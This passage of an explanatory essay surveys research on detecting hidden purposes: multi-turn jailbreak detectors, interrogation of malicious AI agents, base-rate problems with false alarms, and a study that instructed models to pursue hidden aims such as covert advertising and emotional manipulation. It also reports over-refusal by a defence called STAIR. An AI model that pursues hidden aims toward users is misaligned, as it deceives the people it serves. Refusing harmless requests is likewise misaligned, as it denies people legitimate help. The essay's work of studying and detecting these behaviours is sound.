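A list of possible aims could replace the list of roles. Italy might start with "Austria wants a lasting alliance" and "Austria wants Italian territory", and update the probability of each. But the probabilities always add up to 100%, so if Austria's real aim is to provoke a war between Italy and France, evidence for that aim will count towards one of the listed aims. No method in the table would detect the missing aim, except perhaps FRACTAM, which lets a model describe an aim in its own words.

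In the example with two failed quests, Ella's innocence follows from the rules, and no lie by another player can change it. Methods that don't depend on fixed rules can handle open conversation, but open conversation rarely provides such proof. FRACTAM can retrieve everything Austria has said about Munich, but if Austria planned its messages carefully, the chain of evidence will consist of things Austria wanted Italy to believe.

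Combining a strict program with a flexible language model does not always secure the strengths of both. The models that Xu and colleagues tested on Avalon made poor use of the program's probabilities.

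## Hidden purposes outside games

In a seven-player game of Werewolf, each villager knows from the start that exactly two of the other six players are wolves, and knows what wolves want. Everyone has agreed to be lied to, and the roles are usually revealed by the end, so the players and anyone studying them can check who was right. Someone reading the transcript of a business meeting or a chat with an AI assistant doesn't know in advance whether it involves a deceiver. If it does, the deceiver may have an aim nobody anticipated. The other people never agreed to be deceived or suspected, and the truth may never come out.

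Diplomacy is a little closer to ordinary life because it has no secret roles. But its players see everyone's orders each turn and have good reason to expect betrayal, whereas people outside games tend to believe what they hear.

### Disagreements that nobody has noticed

Colleagues can leave a meeting with conflicting intentions even when none of them is hiding anything. *Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a technical lead who tells an engineer, "Go learn Torch before debugging it". The engineer agrees and spends a week on PyTorch, a modern programming library, but the lead meant the older Lua version that the client uses. Neither hesitates or contradicts the other, so the transcript contains no sign of a problem.

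Real transcripts don't come with a list of such disagreements, so Liu and colleagues planted them in artificial ones. For each of 300 test dialogues, GPT-5.4 invented two participants with public profiles, private goals and unstated assumptions, along with a list of points on which they differed. It then wrote their conversation without letting them debate those points openly. A detector reads the transcript and the public profiles and writes multiple-choice questions, and another model answers them as each participant. If the two participants choose different options, they disagree, and no judge has to decide whether they do. (A model does filter out questions that are trivial, repetitive or about something the participants had already debated.)

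The best of nine existing models, GPT-5.4, had an F1 score of 49.5 out of 100 with this method, compared with 32.2 when it just listed the disagreements it suspected. Its score rose to 82.0 when the researchers also gave it the participants' private goals and assumptions. With the same additions, Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, went from 28.0 to 75.8, far above GPT-5.4's score from the transcript and profiles alone. These gains show that the models mainly lacked information they couldn't have got by reading more carefully, though not that they are good at working out what people think, because the private notes nearly reveal the answers.

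Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the task, which raised its score to 51.8, and tested the trained model on 18 real meetings with 43 participants. Its questions exposed an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were real and had not come up. GPT-5.4's questions exposed an average of 1.89, and the number of disagreements that both models missed is unknown.

This method depends on people answering honestly, and a treacherous Austria would choose the same options as a loyal one. Questions can still help with some speakers who are hiding something. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026) tested a moderator that questions AI agents on a social network about their purposes. At a false-alarm rate of 5.5% for both methods, the moderator found 60% of the malicious agents, and a model that only read the content found 50%. People with practice at lying might give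 less away under questioning than these agents did.

### Harmful requests spread over several messages

Some users of AI assistants spread a harmful request over several messages, so that no single message shows what they want. A company can check each message separately or read the conversation as a whole. Whether reading the whole conversation works better depends on how the detector combines the messages.

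Checking messages separately gives a detector many chances to be wrong. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages will wrongly flag about 18% of harmless ten-message conversations, if its mistakes are independent and one flagged message is enough to flag the conversation. In *Efficient and Adaptable Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation*, Hassan, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 2,400 conversations, roughly half of them harmful, both message by message and as whole conversations. The detectors included their own, BAGEL, with all nine of its component models.

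| Detector | Harmful conversations caught: whole / by turn | Harmless conversations flagged: whole / by turn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.4% / 29.1% | 6.2% / 23.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 16.5% / 22.5% | 10.0% / 19.6% |
| BAGEL | 84.5% / 82.0% | 50.8% / 59.7% |

OpenAI's tool caught more harmful conversations when it checked each turn than when it read the whole conversation, but its flags became less informative. It was 1.2 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one, down from 1.8 times. BAGEL did better on both counts when it read the whole conversation, but it still flagged half of the harmless ones.

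In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with GradSafe. This detector pairs a user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, the direction in which training on that reply would adjust the model. It then compares this gradient with the one typical of unsafe requests. They tested it on 537 harmful conversations written by people and 2,000 real conversations of similar length from WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.81 when they took the highest score of any single message and 0.74 when they scored all the user's messages together.

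Their explanation is that harmless messages dilute the signal from the harmful ones. This may be right for Llama, but with Qwen2.5-7B, scoring whole conversations worked better than scoring single messages (0.59 against 0.56), though both scores are close to guessing. On another set of harmful conversations, generated by a program, the Llama version scored 0.50 by single messages and 0.32 by whole conversations, which means it tended to rate whole harmful conversations as safer than ordinary ones. GradSafe uses only the user's messages, and in these conversations the harm typically appeared first in the assistant's replies.

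A detector can also learn how the turns relate to one another. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained such a detector on about 98,600 conversations, including the assistant's replies. On 14,038 test conversations, it caught 92.1% of the harmful ones and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones. Given the same text, a version that averaged the turns caught 75.6% and flagged 4.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 78.3% and flagged 5.8%.

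These are the strongest results for reading whole conversations, but they may be somewhat inflated. Most of the harmless conversations came from collections of ordinary chats and many of the harmful ones from collections of attacks, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise which collection a conversation came from. Hu and colleagues added harmless conversations that resemble attacks, which should reduce this problem.

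Signs of a harmful purpose also build up as a conversation continues. In *TRACE*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) trained a model to note signs of manipulation before it answers. In harmful conversations, it noted at least one sign at 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In harmless conversations, the rate stayed near zero. The seventh-turn figure covers only conversations that lasted that long, but a check on the opening message alone would have missed nearly all the harmful conversations.

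All these tests used finished conversations or simulated attackers, so they don't show how real users would adapt to a detector. Their results also depend heavily on which conversations represent ordinary use. Sheta and colleagues set one GradSafe threshold using 183 artificial chats about subjects such as cooking and travel, and it flagged 8.7% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.85% of the WildChat conversations. A few of those contained attempted attacks, but the great majority of the flags must have been false alarms. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), the false alarm rate on about 1,000 ordinary chats ranged from 0% to 20%, depending on the detector and the data used to set its threshold.

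### Hidden aims in a model's answers

An assistant's answers can serve a hidden purpose too, for example if the company running it has instructed it to promote a product. Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, list ten kinds of "hidden intention" in model outputs:

- strategic vagueness
- false authority
- excessive caution
- invented consensus
- unsafe code
- covert advertising
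- political manipulation
- reinforcing the user's existing beliefs
- emotional manipulation
- disinformation and bias

They include patterns that training produced by accident, which stretches the word "intention". Unsafe code may just be a mistake. One of their real examples of emotional manipulation is Grok 3 mocking a user for ordering a family-size pizza, which is unpleasant but hardly hidden.

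To test detection, they wrote instructions that made two small models pursue one of these aims whenever a certain topic came up and answer normally otherwise. The models produced 4,000 answers, half with a hidden aim. Other models then judged the answers under three conditions: with a description of the particular kind of aim to look for, with descriptions of all ten kinds, or with only a general request to look for manipulation. Each cell shows the share of hidden aims missed, then the share of clean answers wrongly flagged.

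| Judge | Told the kind | Told all ten kinds | Not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12% / 10% | 9% / 29% | 20% / 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18% / 11% | 18% / 21% | 27% / 10% |
| o3 | 22% / 10% | 33% / 13% | 52% / 3% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 7% / 15% | Not tested | 2% / 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the hidden aims, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the clean answers. This is partly because each model's readiness to flag answers changed, but both also became worse at distinguishing answers with hidden aims from clean ones. The average of the miss rate and false-alarm rate rose from 16% to 27.5% for o3 and from 11% to 34% for Claude. Some of Claude's false alarms may have been correct, because an answer labelled clean for one kind of aim could contain another.

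Describing all ten kinds lowered o3's average error from 27.5% to 23%, but it barely changed GPT-4.1's and raised GPT-5.4's by a point. Srivastav and colleagues conclude from the F1 scores that the descriptions help. However, the F1 scores of GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 rose mainly because the two models flagged more answers, which raises F1 when half of the answers have a hidden aim.

Srivastav and colleagues also argue that more capable models don't solve the problem. Their main evidence is that GPT-5.4 did about as well as GPT-4.1, but both are well behind the best models of December 2026. Their claim that real use would be harder than their test is more convincing, because the aims in the test were obvious and each conversation was a single answer.

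Outside the test, there is also no known correct answer to score a judge against. The researchers knew which answers were free of hidden purposes because they controlled the instructions. If a cooking assistant recommends a particular brand of mixer, a user can't see what it would have recommended without a sponsor.

### When one conversation in a thousand hides something

Nobody knows how common hidden purposes are in ordinary conversation, but they are probably far rarer than wolves in Werewolf. As a rough comparison, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000. The study measured possible harm to users, not concealment, so it shows only that one kind of serious problem is rare.

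Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 hides a harmful purpose, and that a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations:

| | Hidden purpose | No hidden purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 flags, or 1.8%, are right, because hidden purposes are so rare in the company's conversations. The detector is 18 times as likely to flag a conversation with a hidden purpose as one without. A likelihood ratio of 18 is enough to make a villager 90% sure that Anna is a wolf, but the villager starts from odds of 1 to 2 and the company from odds of 1 to 999.

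A balanced test set hides this problem. With 1,000 conversations of each kind, the same detector would flag 900 correctly and 50 wrongly, so 95% of its flags would be right. AUC doesn't reveal the problem either, because it doesn't depend on how common hidden purposes are. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for three real detectors: the one by Hu and colleagues, a pattern-matching system from *Peak + Accumulation* (2026), and a scam detector from *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026).

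| Detector | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Flags that were right in the test | Flags that would be right at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 92.1% | 2.8% | 95.9% | 3.2% |
| Pattern matching | 90.8% | 1.2% | 81.5% | 7.0% |
| Scam detector | 98.4% | 2.7% | 96.9% | 3.6% |

When each system is scored on its own test, the pattern-matching system has the lowest share of correct flags, but it has the highest in the last column. Its test had a more realistic proportion of attacks, with 588 among 10,654 conversations.

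F1 can be even more misleading when most of the test items are harmful. In Hassan and colleagues' test of single prompts, the detector StruQ had the highest F1 score, 88.0, although it flagged 73% of the harmless prompts. Flagging every prompt would have scored 88.6, which implies that about 80% of the prompts were malicious.

Reducing false alarms helps far more here than catching the last few harmful conversations. Even if the detector in the example caught all 100 harmful conversations, only 2% of its flags would be right. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates that cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 47.4%. It also suggests checking only at important decisions, where deception is likely to be more common. A bank, for example, could check conversations only when someone asks to move money.

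A second check can help too. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, the probability after two flags is about 24%. But another model reading the same words will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the answer to a question or a record of what the person did.

### The cost of suspecting honest people

The detector in the example flags about 55 honest conversations for every one that hides a harmful purpose. Let p be the probability that a flag is right. Acting on a flag is worthwhile if

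p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × cost of wrongly suspecting someone

At 1.8%, the harm prevented has to be more than 55 times the harm done by a mistake. A brief warning about a possible scam could easily pass this test, since the victim might lose their savings. But warnings become less useful if people see too many of them, as noted in the scam study. All four false alarms in that study were honest exchanges that began with a wrong number. Closing someone's account or reporting them to the police is much harder to justify on the same evidence.

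People with legitimate reasons to discuss sensitive subjects are also more likely to be wrongly refused, because they look more like people with harmful reasons. Miah and colleagues tested a defence called STAIR on two sets of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and it fully answered only 44% of one set and 62% of the other. The model they trained answered about 93% of each set, as did the unprotected model they started from, so making a model safer doesn't require this many refusals.

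In a meeting, even an accurate detector could do harm if only the manager sees its results. Liu and colleagues warn against using their detector for covert monitoring or decisions about hiring and pay, because the private aims it infers are guesses. They recommend getting everyone's consent, showing everyone the results, and treating different answers as a reason to talk.

A company that bans an honest user may never learn of its mistake, whereas villagers who eliminate an innocent player often find out at once. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company, which makes Claude, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These bans cover many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported regions, so most may have nothing to do with hidden purposes. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but this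 isn't the error rate for all bans, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal and others who were wrongly banned may have left without appealing.
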